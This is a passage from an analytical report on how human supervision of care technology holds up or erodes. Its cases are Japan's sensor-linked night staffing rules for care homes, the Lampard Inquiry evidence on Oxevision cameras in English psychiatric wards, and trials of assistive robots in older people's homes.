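| M | 2.76 | 3.07 |
| N | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| O | 2.65 | 2.74 |
| P | 2.67 | 2.70 |
| Q | 2.89 | 3.08 |

Three of the five still had more staff at the end than the old rule required. The new minimum therefore requires slightly fewer staff than the best result in the trials and far fewer than the typical one. The ministry acknowledged that only some homes had managed with fewer staff, and that it found no significant link between the staffing a home reached and its residents, workers or technology. Since nobody could predict which homes would succeed, it made sense to require each home to run its own trial.

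In the SOMPO homes, care workers' daytime working time fell to 76% of its earlier level. But helpers whom the company had assigned to meals, cleaning and other indirect tasks did a further 17%, so the total fell by only about 6%. When the ministry presented these results, members of its advisory council objected that the figures for residents per worker left out these helpers. At night, when there were no helpers, working time fell to 87% of its earlier level, and the share spent on direct care fell from 34% to 30%. Part of this came from moving tasks to the day shift.

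During the trials, outside nurses checked whether the SOMPO homes were providing adequate care, which is more than most studies of care technology have done. However, the homes kept their normal number of staff in the building and told some of them to wait without working. This protected residents, but it also meant that the remaining workers had help nearby, so the trials are a poor guide to how a home would manage without the extra staff.

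Homes that want the lower ratio must use the same arrangement in their own trials. Under *Points to Note on Staffing Standards for Homes Pioneering Productivity Improvement* (2024), a home must show four things by comparing the same workers and residents before and after:

- care workers spend a larger share of their time on direct care;
- residents' well-being and functioning have not worsened;
- working hours and overtime have fallen;
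- staff are under no more psychological strain.

The final version is stricter than the ministry's first proposal, which ruled out only a "marked" worsening in well-being and strain. Homes must also repeat the measurements every year, so this is one of the few schemes that include checks for changes after the first months.

Even so, none of the four measures covers visits to rooms, the time staff take to answer alerts, or events the sensors missed. The share of time spent on direct care can also rise while residents receive less care. If staff used to work 100 hours, 45 on direct care, and now work 85 hours, 40 on direct care, the share has risen from 45% to 47% but residents have lost five hours of care. The wording on rounds is also weaker than in 2021. The ministry's earlier list of safeguards included individual visits to anyone who needs them, but homes now need only consider scheduled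 rounds for residents whose safety requires special attention.

Rasmussen's pressures are visible at the national level too. The cabinet had committed to deciding on staffing by the end of the 2023 financial year, and a council chaired by the prime minister was pressing for faster digitalisation. The progress indicators the government was considering included equipment installed, overtime, paid leave and staffing levels. Several members of the advisory council warned against treating lower staffing as a foregone conclusion and asked for measures of residents' safety and dignity. The yearly well-being survey partly meets that request, but it would not show that staff in a home took twice as long to answer alerts as a year earlier, unless residents became unhappy enough to say so.

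### When fewer visits are better

Supporters of these changes can reply that the old rounds were never a good standard. A worker who opens the door every two hours wakes people who need sleep, and usually finds nothing wrong. In the ministry's 2022 trials, more residents with sensors scored at least 14 out of 25 on a well-being questionnaire after the trials than before them. SOMPO staff said that residents slept better when a device turned them in bed instead of a worker coming in to do it. At three homes run by another company, Charm Care, sensors and more absorbent nappies helped reduce night-time changes from 2.2 to 1.4 per resident, and the risk of pressure ulcers stayed the same or improved for about 90% of residents. Without a comparison group, it is unclear whether the other 10% would have got worse anyway.

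Privacy can also be a reason to use sensors, because some people would rather have a device under the mattress than a stranger with a torch beside the bed. The 2024 notice requires homes to explain the sensors and obtain consent from residents or their families, and lets them ask for a sensor to be switched off. But consent means little if people don't know what they are agreeing to, and in the ministry's anonymous survey some relatives said they had no idea how the home was using the equipment.

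The exchange works differently in Sweden and Norway. In Swedish municipal home care, people can agree to have a camera visit at night instead of one in person. At set times, a worker in an office switches on the camera, looks briefly and sends a colleague if something seems wrong. Emilsson, Karlsson and Svensson described a similar use of cameras in nursing homes. With camera visits, unlike bed sensors, a person still looks at every resident on a round, whether or not there has been an alert. The visits may therefore catch some problems that no sensor would report.

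Camera visits should also be easier to audit than visits in person, since software can record when each one starts and how long it lasts. A municipality could see if the average visit shrank from 40 seconds to 10 over a year. But a municipality that has replaced most of its night visits may be tempted to save more by cutting the mobile team as well. Norway's national programme for welfare technology has grouped its benefits into better quality, saved time and avoided costs, and the last two are much easier to count. With a smaller team, a person who fell would wait longer for help, even though the worker at the screen would notice the fall as quickly as before.

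A Japanese care home that informs residents and families, completes its trial and reports a lower staff level has openly delegated part of its supervision, which is different from erosion. Supervision can still erode afterwards from that lower level, with fewer spare checks to make up for those that lapse.

### Who takes the blame, and who approved the system?

If a sensor fails after the second worker has gone home and a resident lies on the floor until morning, the signature on the round sheet is that of the one worker still on duty. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, would call that worker a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the human nearest to a failed automated system often absorbs the blame in a similar way, which protects the reputation of the system and the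 organisation behind it.

Her cases included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. At Three Mile Island, a misleading indicator led operators to believe that an open valve had closed. On the Air France flight, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in a situation they did not understand. Public accounts of both accidents focused on human error, although designers and managers had shaped what the operators and pilots could see and do.

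One reply is that the phrase could excuse too much. A worker who sees an alert, has time to respond and carries on watching television deserves blame, even if the system is flawed. Elish's argument concerns people with little control, so applying it requires finding out how much control a person had. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, a worker whom the rota left alone with 40 residents was not an effective overseer, and responsibility shifts to whoever approved the rota. Elish also worked from a few famous accidents, which cannot show how often blame falls on the wrong person. Families and regulators may well pursue the care home instead of the worker.

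In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee automated decisions. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, and that the policies create a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt flawed systems on the grounds that a human remains in charge. A staffing rule could create the same false sense of security if a minister defended it by pointing to a night worker who has no time to supervise.

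Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm, provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and submit both to public review before going ahead. He did not propose simply removing the oversight requirement, which would leave the same flawed system without a check that, though imperfect, catches some errors. His proposal is harder to defend against the objection that it holds new systems to a standard existing practice has never met. Care homes never had to prove that a tired worker on her third round would notice a stroke, and residents continue to depend on her while a home waits for evidence about sensors.

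Japan's approach comes closer to Green's proposal than most. The ministry debated the change in a public council, published unflattering results and made each home hold a trial first. But each home gathers its own evidence and stands to save money if the trial succeeds, and the authority that receives the evidence mainly reads meeting minutes. The trial shows whether staff and residents are coping, but doesn't test whether the remaining workers would notice a resident in trouble if the sensor didn't raise an alert.

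## Did cameras on English psychiatric wards replace the checks they were meant to support?

Japan allows care homes to employ fewer night staff if they install enough sensors. When English mental health trusts, the public bodies that run psychiatric hospitals, put cameras in patients' bedrooms, staff still had to check on patients as often as before. But on at least some wards, staff looked at a screen instead of going to see the patient.

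The fullest evidence about this camera system, Oxevision, comes from the Lampard Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry into the deaths of more than 2,000 people under the care of Essex mental health services between 2000 and 2023. In July 2026 the Inquiry heard from bereaved families, ward staff, other trusts, an expert nurse and two statisticians.

### How the cameras should work

Oxevision uses an infrared camera and software to track movement and unusual activity in a bedroom, and can measure pulse and breathing rate from a distance. Half of England's mental health trusts have used it, according to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*. Williamson (2026), in *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech*, reports that the camera records around the clock and that staff can open clear, identifiable video at any time on a handheld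 device or wall screen.

A nurse can use the system to take a patient's pulse without waking them. Statisticians Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou of the University of Oxford told the Inquiry that these readings can match ordinary measurements under specific conditions. The patient has to keep still, tattoos can interfere, and the tests covered a limited range of skin tones.

The system also sends alerts about what a patient is doing, such as spending a long time in the bathroom, which can be a sign of danger. Staff can't tell from the alert whether the patient is unwell or washing her hair, so a worker has to notice the alert, go to the room and find out.

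Staff must also observe patients, whether or not there has been an alert. Depending on the risk, they check on a patient at intervals or, in one-to-one observation, stay with the patient all the time. Jill Archibald, the consultant nurse who advised the Inquiry, said observations work best when they are "human, relational, and patient-centred".

According to the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026), the North East London trust (NELFT) told staff in its written procedure that Oxevision was a "safety net" between required observations and did not replace them. Cameras used this way make patients safer only if staff largely keep up their own checks. Suppose routine checks catch 90 of every 100 emergencies in time, and the cameras catch half of those the checks miss, for a total of 95. If staff come to rely on the cameras and their own checks catch only 70,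 the cameras catch another 15 and the total is 85, which is fewer than the 90 caught without cameras. In this example, patients are less safe with cameras than without them if staff checks catch fewer than 80.

These figures are invented, and a real system would catch some kinds of emergency more reliably than others. But the figures show how the same cameras could protect patients on one ward and endanger them on another, depending on what staff do between alerts.

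### Three inquests

Staff had not observed Morgan-Rose Hart for about 50 minutes when they found her, although someone should have checked on her in person after she had been in the bathroom for three minutes. The coroner was concerned that some staff were using Oxevision instead of face-to-face observation. Replacing in-person checks in this way removes the protection that was supposed to remain if an alert failed or nobody answered it.

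Elise Sebastian was 16 when she died in 2021. Staff had muted the alert, and a lawyer for her family told Hits Radio that they left her alone for nearly 30 minutes. EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* (2026) mentions testimony to the Inquiry about staff on other wards muting alerts or turning down the volume.

In Nicholas Markham's case, the coroner found that the system had given undue reassurance, but judged that earlier action would not have changed the outcome. Better supervision therefore would not always have saved a patient who was supervised badly, and a patient can also die soon after a careful check.

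A coroner can raise a concern about a practice without establishing how common it is. Inquests follow deaths, so they leave out the nights when an alert brought a nurse in time and cannot show how staff ordinarily use the system. EconoTimes, citing the Guardian, reports that five patients whom Oxevision was monitoring at the Essex trust died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years. To interpret that number, we would need to know how many patients the cameras monitored and how many similar patients died on wards without them.

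The maker's figures have the same weakness in reverse, because they count only successful responses. Laura Cozens, head of patient safety at LIO, the company formerly called Oxehealth, told the Inquiry in October 2025 that the system had helped staff respond to 1,774 incidents in which patients could otherwise have come to serious harm. She said it had played a critical role in preventing falls on a dementia ward. Some of these responses may well have saved lives, but the figures don't show how many alerts went unanswered, or how many of the patients a nurse would have found on her next round.

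Staff also falsified records in ways that did not require a camera. Bereaved mothers described failures in observation and falsified records on the wards where their daughters were patients. Louise Borton, one of the staff witnesses, knew of concerns that colleagues wrote up observations later than the time they put on the form. Another, Chloe Cawston, had seen text copied from one care plan to another. Staff can sign for a check they have not made whether or not a ward has Oxevision, so some of the failures on these wards would probably have happened without it.

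The system might even make false records harder to produce. Zoe Bunting, who thought it had minimal benefits, said the one clear benefit was that staff had less scope to fill in records afterwards. A timestamped pulse reading is better evidence than a tick on a sheet, but it proves only that somebody used the system at that moment, and a manager could mistake it for proof of a visit.

### Not enough staff and too many alerts

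All the staff witnesses described pressure on staffing. Brian O'Donnell said there was sometimes not enough time to check on every patient as often as required. He said that when staff raised concerns that a ward was unsafe, managers replied that they could not get more people.

On a hypothetical ward, ten patients each need a check four times an hour. If each check takes a minute and a half, including the walk, the 40 checks would take one worker the whole hour. Doing them on a screen, at 15 seconds each, would take ten minutes. A worker who was looking after a distressed patient while two colleagues were missing would have an obvious reason to use the screen.

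Bunting thought that staffing levels had also influenced decisions about how closely to observe patients. If so, comparing completed checks with planned checks would understate the problem, because a short-staffed ward could plan fewer checks and complete them all.

Beverly Switzer, a healthcare assistant, gave the clearest account of cameras replacing checks. She told the Lampard Inquiry that she had used Oxevision to carry out level 2 observations, which staff make at intervals. Her only training came from another healthcare assistant, who showed her how the system worked. She could not recall receiving a copy of the trust's procedure.

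Switzer's own practice probably didn't erode, because nothing in her account suggests that she started by visiting patients and gradually stopped. She seems to have learned to use the system this way from the beginning. The practice could still have come from organisational drift among earlier workers, but the evidence doesn't establish what they did.

Dawn Low said the noise from the alerts was constant and staff ignored it. This sounds like alarm fatigue, and muting the alerts would be a natural next step for someone who hears them all night. But Low also said she had worked several shifts before she knew what Oxevision was. A worker who does not know what an alert means will not respond to it, even the first time she hears it.

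Training would have helped Low, but colleagues who knew the sound and had stopped reacting to it probably needed the system to give fewer unnecessary alerts. The testimony, like the studies of hospital alarms, is good evidence that staff ignored alerts, but it cannot show that they had once answered them promptly.

Some staff saw benefits in the system. Cawston said it was good for monitoring physical health and sleep, but that it should not replace in-person checks and that some staff had misused it. Archibald valued what it showed of patients' bedrooms when no one else was there. But in her experience, someone had to be responsible for carrying the device and answering the alerts, so "you almost have to put Oxevision on observations". She said it had added work and had not saved time.

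A ward that follows Archibald's advice needs someone to carry the device in addition to the staff who do the usual observations. If it cannot spare that person, either the alerts or the observations will suffer. Managers who introduced the system without allowing time for it therefore made the existing staff shortage worse, and then gave staff a quick way to appear to cope with it.

### How the trusts' policies differed

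Trusts that had used the same system reached very different decisions about it.

| Trust | Where it used Oxevision | Consent | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North East London (NELFT) | Bedrooms, seclusion rooms and crisis suites | Not required at first, later opt-in for bedrooms | Ended on most wards, still on by default in seclusion rooms and crisis suites |
| Oxford Health | 25 of 26 wards | Opt-in, with exceptions | In wide use |
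| East London (ELFT) | Seclusion areas on 13 wards | Not always sought | In use |
| South London and Maudsley (SLaM) | One seclusion room and a unit for one patient | Not sought | Ended in 2022 |
| Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys | Wards, officially at night | Opt-out, which clinicians can override | Under review |
| Leicestershire | Pilot only | No current use | Decided against it |

NELFT began in June 2021 with a seclusion suite, where staff isolate a patient who may be a danger to others. A safety assessment that month covered the possibility that a patient's location or activity would pose a risk and the staff member using the system would not act on it. It rated this risk acceptable.

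That may have been reasonable for a seclusion suite, where staff concentrate on one patient, but it is harder to justify on an ordinary ward, where a few workers look after many people behind closed doors. Between March 2023 and mid-2024, NELFT made the system available in all bedrooms on 13 wards. The risk that nobody acts on an alert is also much more serious if staff skip the observations meant to catch what the cameras miss.

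At first, NELFT's staff had to inform patients about the system but did not need their consent. By October 2023, the trust was on the 38th version of its procedure, which kept bedroom cameras off unless patients opted in. In 2025, when the trust was considering a new four-year contract, its managers asked for a review. The reviewers found insufficient evidence that the system achieved its aims, little evidence that patients had given informed consent free from coercion, and significant safety concerns. They recommended ending the system's use in all bedrooms and phasing it out in seclusion rooms and in the suites where people wait for assessment during a mental health crisis.

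NELFT has since removed it from most wards, but another internal paper in January 2026 recommended keeping it in seclusion rooms and crisis suites, with stronger controls, to monitor vital signs. Approaching a very distressed patient to take their pulse can be dangerous for both the patient and staff, so the case for a camera is stronger there than in a bedroom.

Oxford Health, by contrast, expanded its use of Oxevision from six rooms in 2017 to 25 of its 26 mental health wards, including an eating disorder ward due to receive it in June 2026. Before expanding, the trust had called for greater transparency from the supplier in its report on the pilot, and had at one point stopped using the system until it received assurances about governance and security.

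Bedroom cameras at Oxford Health stay off until the patient agrees, although clinicians may override the wishes of someone who lacks the capacity to decide. Feedback from staff and patients was generally positive. When the trust tried to analyse the benefits in 2024, it had lost access to some of its clinical systems, which limited what it could measure. We can therefore infer from the trust's continued use of the cameras that people there were fairly satisfied, but not whether patients were safer or staff still made all their checks.

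SLaM told the Inquiry that it had identified no issues with Oxevision in one seclusion room and a single-patient unit. It stopped using the system in both places in 2022 because the placements changed. Staff in the seclusion room had used it for additional remote checks. Neither place resembled an ordinary ward at night, when one worker may have to observe several patients and answer several alerts.

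The Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys trust intended staff to use Oxevision only at night, for vital signs and certain alerts, but its monthly reports for 2024 showed that they also used it during the day. A trust witness said such figures would not appear now. The reports do not show whether daytime use replaced in-person checks or added to them. Still, they gave managers a reason to investigate before a patient came to harm, which signed observation sheets would not have done.

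In Essex, pressure came from a patient. Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), an account by a campaign group, reports that in March 2026 the health service ombudsman ordered the Essex trust to compensate her for failings in how it had used the system. A rapid review by the trust identified the options of pausing Oxevision or continuing to use it with immediate controls. The trust kept the system, changed to opt-in consent and commissioned a wider review. In October 2025, according to NSUN, a mental health campaign network, the trust had accepted that "there is the possibility" of misuse.

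Opt-in consent gives patients more control, and a worker can't replace a visit with a camera that is switched off. But if only some of a ward's cameras are on, a worker who is used to waiting for alerts may wrongly assume that a patient in an unmonitored room is safe because no alert has come. Staff on every shift would need to know which rooms the system covers.

### Do the cameras make wards safer?

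The system might have prevented enough harm to be worth keeping, even if some staff misused the cameras. Donnelly and Christodoulou assessed 45 papers that the Inquiry gave them and concluded that the research provides "only limited and cautious support" for using the system on mental health wards. None of the papers was a randomised trial of the system on such wards.

An early study by Ndebele and colleagues (2022) compared a men's psychiatric intensive care ward in the 12 months before and after it installed Oxevision in 12 bedrooms. It covered 31 patients and found fewer assaults and less emergency sedation afterwards. Two of its authors worked for Oxevision's maker. The study had no comparison ward, so the change could have come from different patients, new staff or something else that year.

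Ndebele and colleagues (2024) improved on this design by including wards without Oxevision. They reported that self-harm in bedrooms fell by 44% relative to these wards, but the fall on the Oxevision wards themselves was 22% and not statistically significant.

The rest of the difference came from the comparison wards, where self-harm rose. The size of that rise follows from the two percentages. If self-harm on the Oxevision wards was 0.78 times its earlier level, and that was 0.56 times what the comparison wards would lead one to expect, then

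change on comparison wards = 0.78 ÷ 0.56 = 1.39

or an increase of about 39%. Had something also been driving up self-harm on the Oxevision wards, the cameras might deserve credit for preventing it. With so few wards, though, the increase could reflect the arrival of one or two very unwell patients. Nobody has explained it. In a critical commentary, Chua and colleagues argued that the 44% figure exaggerated the benefit, and Christodoulou considered this a fair criticism.

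Kekic and colleagues (2026) combined incident reports from six trusts and found that Oxevision was associated with fewer safety incidents. Their paper extends a 2023 paper that a journal retracted because its conflict-of-interest section did not mention that some authors worked for Oxevision's maker. Those authors had named their employer elsewhere in the paper, and Kekic disagreed with the retraction on behalf of all the authors. The 2026 analysis assumes, without a formal test, that Oxevision has the same underlying effect everywhere. That is probably wrong if staff on some wards use it as a backup to checks and staff on others use it as a replacement.

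Griffiths and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 studies of surveillance technology on mental health wards and judged the studies too different to combine. They found insufficient evidence that the technology improves safety or reduces costs.

Fiona Scolding, the maker's barrister, argued to the statisticians that doctors often rely on observational studies, that companies often fund research on their own products, and that randomised trials are hard to run with patients who may be too ill to consent. Donnelly and Christodoulou largely agreed, but they thought a trial was possible if experts in ethics and mental health helped to design it. They also said that company-funded research needs safeguards, such as having someone analyse the data without knowing which wards had the system. They had not noticed a systematic bias in the studies with conflicts of interest, though there were too few to be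 confident.

Donnelly pointed out that researchers planning a trial would also need to consider whether patients with Oxevision would receive fewer visits in person. If the trial ward kept all its observations, good results would show that the cameras work as an addition to them, but would be weak evidence about wards where staff had started to use the cameras as a replacement. Measuring visits as well as self-harm and falls would help to explain why the system succeeded on one ward and failed on another.

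### Savings that depended on fewer observations

Trusts considering Oxevision had access to information suggesting that it would probably save them money. Four economic analyses estimated its costs and benefits, all with declared conflicts of interest. Malcolm and colleagues, whose research institute received funding from Oxevision's maker, produced two of them. In both, nearly all the estimated savings came from fewer hours of one-to-one observation.

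The researchers' model of an acute adult ward assumed that these hours would fall by 20%. The confidence interval ran from a 36% decrease to a 13% increase, so the data were compatible with no reduction. When the researchers left out one-to-one observation, the system no longer saved money.

In their model of psychiatric intensive care, an average ward saved about £72,000 a year. The model assumed a 7% fall in one-to-one observation hours, although the data were compatible with an increase of up to 41%. Without that assumption, the saving was £1,140. At the model's rate of £30 an hour for night staff, the remaining £70,860 would pay for about 2,360 hours of observation a year, or six and a half hours a night.

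A hospital can save those hours only if a worker who would have sat with a patient no longer does. But Chiara Bartlam, representing the charity INQUEST, pointed out to the statisticians that the Inquiry had repeatedly heard that Oxevision should not replace one-to-one observation. The economic papers themselves described the system as an addition to standard care.

The two positions are compatible. A clinical team might see from several quiet nights that a patient no longer needs constant company, and decide to reduce the level of observation. The team would then be delegating openly. The danger is that a manager who has promised savings will expect observation hours to fall whether or not patients have improved.

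In Wright and Singh's study of two dementia wards, hours of enhanced observation dropped by 71% after the wards began to use Oxevision, and patients had fewer falls at night. But the observation policy changed during the study, so the researchers did not analyse the drop in hours further. The cameras might have made constant observation less necessary, or managers might have reduced it for other reasons.

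In July 2026, a journal retracted another analysis, by Buckley and colleagues. The editors' reasons included inconsistent data sources, the researchers' lack of access to some of the clinical data, and a risk of bias from competing interests. Trust managers who had relied on the paper would have had little chance of discovering these problems themselves.

This evidence does not show that any trust cut its staff because of an economic model. In the models, the cash savings came from hiring fewer agency workers while keeping staffing at a safe level. But the business case rewarded different behaviour from the safety rules. A ward that followed the rules by keeping every observation and assigning someone to answer alerts would save little or nothing. Trusts also did not always act on their own doubts. Williamson reports that one spent more than £2.4 million on Oxevision despite a critical internal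 report.

Even so, staffing is a better explanation than incentives for what individual workers did. A healthcare assistant gains nothing from a trust's budget forecast, and nothing in Switzer's account suggests that a manager told her to save money. Incentives probably mattered more in decisions about buying the system, setting staff levels and continuing a contract. A contract can help here, as it did at NELFT, where the approaching renewal gave managers a reason to ask whether the system was worth keeping.

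### The request to suspend Oxevision

In December 2025, lawyers for families and campaigners asked Baroness Kate Lampard, chair of the Lampard Inquiry, to recommend that the Essex trust stop using Oxevision in bedrooms. She decided to seek more evidence first, and devoted hearings in October 2026 to resuscitation, and to observations and the use of technology (Lampard Inquiry, *October 2026 Hearing*, 2026).

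At the hearing on 20 October, Peter Mant, a barrister representing more than 70 bereaved families, asked for a suspension across England. He argued that staff had relied on remote monitoring instead of visits, which gave them fewer chances to care for patients directly. Brenda Campbell, representing other families, wanted the system removed from bedrooms and wards altogether, partly because of privacy. Tammy Smith, whose daughter Sophie Alderman died in an Essex hospital in 2022 while Oxevision was monitoring her, had told the Inquiry that the cameras made her daughter's paranoia worse.

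Cozens acknowledged that the system may not suit everyone and that filming a patient 24 hours a day was "possibly" a very significant invasion of privacy. In the maker's view, these drawbacks have to be weighed against the falls and other incidents that the system helps staff prevent.

A suspension would stop staff from using the cameras in place of visits and would spare patients the distress of being filmed, but it would not give staff more time. On a ward where staff cannot complete their observations, those without a screen might visit more patients, or they might miss the same checks and record them as done. Some patients would lose a backup that had worked for them. The case for suspension is strongest on wards where nobody can show that staff are still making their checks in person.

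Archibald recommended changes that could apply wherever the system remains in use. She wanted a clinical reason and consent for each patient, face-to-face training, and audits that include the experience of patients and families. She also called for clear national standards on how staff must respond to an alert, and for an auditable log of each worker's access to the system. A trust could use such a log to check whether someone had looked at a patient on a screen at the time of an observation.

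Lampard had said she would make interim recommendations if she identified issues that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety", according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026). She had not announced a decision when the lawyers made their requests on 20 October.

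## Who supervises a machine in a private home?

If staff skip a check on a hospital ward, a colleague, a manager or eventually a coroner may discover it. In a private home, a skipped check may go unnoticed because the person receiving care is often alone with the machine.

Four kinds of people could supervise it.

| Overseer | What they can see | When they are available | What could weaken their supervision |
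|---|---|---|---|
| Person receiving care | What the machine does nearby | Nearly always, unless asleep or unwell | Illness, cognitive decline, getting used to faults |
| Relative | Everything during a visit, otherwise alerts and perhaps images | Around work, sleep and travel | Long quiet periods, tiredness |
| Visiting care worker | The person and the machine together | A few short visits a day or a week | Rushed visits, changes of staff, doubt about whose job it is |
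| Remote operator | Camera images, sensor readings and logs | Working hours or booked sessions | Too many homes to watch, lost connections |

The last column is mostly inference from what happens in hospitals and care homes.

### Ten robots in Milan and Badajoz

*User feedback and remote supervision for assisted living with mobile robots* (Luperto, Romeo and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of a wheeled robot called Giraff-X in older people's apartments in Italy and Spain. The results cover ten people with an average age of 75, who each had the robot for 10 to 23 weeks, for a total of 132 weeks. All lived independently and had no cognitive impairment.

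A few times a day, the robot left its charging station and searched for the resident to give a reminder, ask a question or ask them to step on a scale. Technicians and caregivers could monitor its position, battery and sensors on a web page and replay past events at up to 20 times normal speed. Residents could stop the robot with an emergency button, disable the whole system with another button, or ask a technician to turn it off.

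The system called for 1,539 reminders, questions and weighings. The robots completed 1,130 of them and failed at 177. They skipped or broke off the other 232, for example because the resident was out or the system was offline.

The robots also lost track of where they were 455 times, about once for every 30 metres they travelled. Luperto and colleagues report that a lost robot usually had to ask the resident for help. If this happened in even half of the cases, each resident would have helped the robot about 1.7 times a week on average.

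According to the paper, remote support resolved most problems and reduced home visits, but the paper doesn't count how often technicians stepped in. In the cases it describes in detail, the technicians relied on the resident to notice something odd and contact them, then replayed the log to find out what had happened.

At midnight one night in Milan, a microphone wrongly registered a call for help. The robot spent half an hour looking for the resident, who was in his bedroom with the door closed. It then got stuck behind another door and asked aloud for help. He woke up, cancelled the search and went back to bed. Two hours later the robot's battery was nearly empty, so it woke him again and he took it to its charger. He contacted the technicians in the morning.

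The resident supervised the robot well that night, but only because he was healthy enough to get up twice. Luperto and colleagues describe how the robot handles a call for help: it finds the person and confirms the request, and then a phone call alerts a caregiver. Someone who had really fallen behind the closed door might have waited a long time because the robot could not get in.

The same man was also sometimes mistaken about the robot. A few days later he reported that it was standing motionless in the middle of the room. The log showed that he was blocking its way to the charger by standing there to watch it. Another time he thought it had been moving around while he was out, but he had come home briefly and left again, which had triggered a visit from the robot. The technicians' explanations reassured him both times.

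Some residents complained that the robot "had gone insane" when it asked them random questions, such as what their neighbour on the bus had been wearing. The robot was working as intended, since clinicians had wanted to use these questions to assess residents' cognition. The complaints were still useful, and the team dropped the questions.

Residents asked for support most often in the early days. They may have become less watchful later, but the team was also fixing faults, and residents were learning which odd behaviour was harmless. As with overrides, a fall in requests is hard to interpret without a separate count of the robot's faults.

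The robots were idle about 98% of the time, and most of the critical problems that residents reported began then, with unexpected events such as a power cut or a robot losing contact with its charger. Watching the robots only while they moved would therefore not have been enough.

After the trial, residents gave a median rating of five out of five for how safe they felt while the robot was moving, although its navigation sometimes failed. The robots hit nobody and damaged nothing, so residents had good reason to feel safe. But people can feel comfortable with a machine that often fails to do its job, so high ratings don't mean that anyone has noticed its faults.

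The results leave out four other participants. Two had poor internet connections, and a 92-year-old kept the system off throughout. The fourth lived in an assisted living facility whose managers turned off the robot because of the coronavirus lockdown. Poor connections are a problem for remote supervision in general, because the fault that disables the robot can also cut off the person who is supposed to notice.

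### Does attachment make a person a weaker overseer?

De Graaf and colleagues placed 70 robots in people's homes for up to six months and collected questionnaires and interviews at six points. Ratings of the robot fell at first and rose later. Before the robot arrived, people's expectations about using and controlling it mattered most to them. Once they had it, they cared more about whether it was useful, enjoyable, attractive and good company.

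As with the Dutch robot SARA, these ratings show growing acceptance, but not whether people were checking the robot less carefully.

People can become strongly attached to a robot within a few months. *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults* (2023) describes a study in which Osaka University researchers lent a humanoid robot to 13 people, with an average age of 83, for between 32 and 134 days. Most had some cognitive decline, and their average score on a standard test of cognition was 24.9 out of 30. They could talk to the robot whenever they liked. After the researchers took it away, participants still felt close to it, and some felt lonely and distressed. They also said the relationship had been meaningful and they were happy to have the memories.

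The Osaka paper discusses an earlier experiment by Maris and colleagues, in which 14 older people met a humanoid robot eight times over four weeks. Average attachment did not change significantly, but two people were highly attached throughout. Maris and colleagues warned that these two might trust and rely on the robot too much. Everyone who considered the robot deceptive was at least moderately attached to it, so this belief did not prevent attachment.

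*A Robot Keeps Elders Company: What Can Families Do Less Of?* (Lin, 2026), an article for a Taiwanese news site, mentions similar results from South Korea. Interviews with people living alone with a companion robot called Hyodol suggested that treating it like a person could give them emotional support and a sense of independence. Some also relied on it too much, became frustrated with it, or worried about their side of a relationship in which each looked after the other.

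Attachment to a robot could strengthen or weaken supervision. Someone who is fond of a robot spends more time with it and might notice unusual behaviour quickly. But they might also make excuses for it, or hide a fault because they fear that somebody will take it away. This fear is understandable given the distress in Osaka.

One of the Milan residents liked seeing the robot wander around the house and kept it for two months after the trial. Feedback from that home was positive, which could mean the robot was working well or that the resident no longer mentioned its faults.

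None of these studies tested whether people who are attached to a machine supervise it less well. To test this, researchers could give every participant's machine the same harmless fault, such as a reminder that comes an hour late, once in the second week and again in the twelfth. They could then compare how often people with strong and weak attachments reported it. Participants would have to agree beforehand that researchers might introduce faults deliberately, and the study would need many more than 13 participants.

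Cognitive decline is a more certain problem. A person whose memory is getting worse may forget by evening that the robot gave the wrong reminder that morning. Their supervision can weaken over a year even if they never become careless or fond of the machine. Most of the Osaka participants had a relative who visited about once a month, so a problem could continue for weeks before anyone else had a chance to see it.

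### When a relative can leave the house

*A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes a home where the main overseer is the wife of the man receiving care. Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old in New Hampshire, has dementia and a brain injury from a 2012 car crash. His wife Brenda looks after him from a motorised wheelchair. The couple had struggled to find enough home care workers, and Brenda wrote to a robotics professor to ask about robotic dogs.

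Instead, they got a wheeled Stretch 4 robot, which they call Robbie. Several times a day it leaves its charging station and prompts Brian to eat lunch or drink water, or asks whether he wants to exercise. If he says yes, it plays a workout video on its screen. A University of New Hampshire laboratory runs the project, which has a $2.8 million federal grant, according to Sanborn, who writes for the university.

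Lin reports that Brenda used to be afraid to leave Brian alone for long, so she had groceries delivered. With the robot there, she can go shopping herself and take short breaks, which is a large benefit for someone who provides care all day. Her delegation is also open and deliberate, since she knows what the robot does and has chosen to rely on it for a while.

But when Brenda is out, the person closest to the robot is a man with dementia. Someone needs to decide beforehand what should happen if he refuses lunch, says yes and then does nothing, or doesn't answer at all. Lin adds that families should agree on who charges the robot, who updates its schedule and who watches for sensor errors and lost connections.

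Supervision could easily weaken in a household like this. A carer might ring home halfway through her first few shopping trips. After twenty trips without a problem, she may stop ringing and start staying out longer, although she can learn little from twenty trips about an emergency that happens once in two hundred trips. She might still be right to worry less, because constant anxiety is hard to live with and rarely prevents an accident.

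The Marquis household has more support than most families could expect. Hello Robot, the manufacturer, sells the Stretch 4 for $29,950 but does not yet sell it directly to individuals for help at home, according to Lin. Home use is limited to small trials with engineers and occupational therapists. A family that eventually buys one and has no research team will have to do more of the supervision itself.

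Relatives who live elsewhere have a harder job. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that families often install and troubleshoot the equipment in private homes. A daughter may therefore choose the alert settings, receive the alerts and judge whether she responded quickly enough. If she silences her phone during a meeting, there may be nobody else to receive an alert. Adding her brother to the app would help if they agreed on who answers when, but otherwise each might assume that the other had checked.

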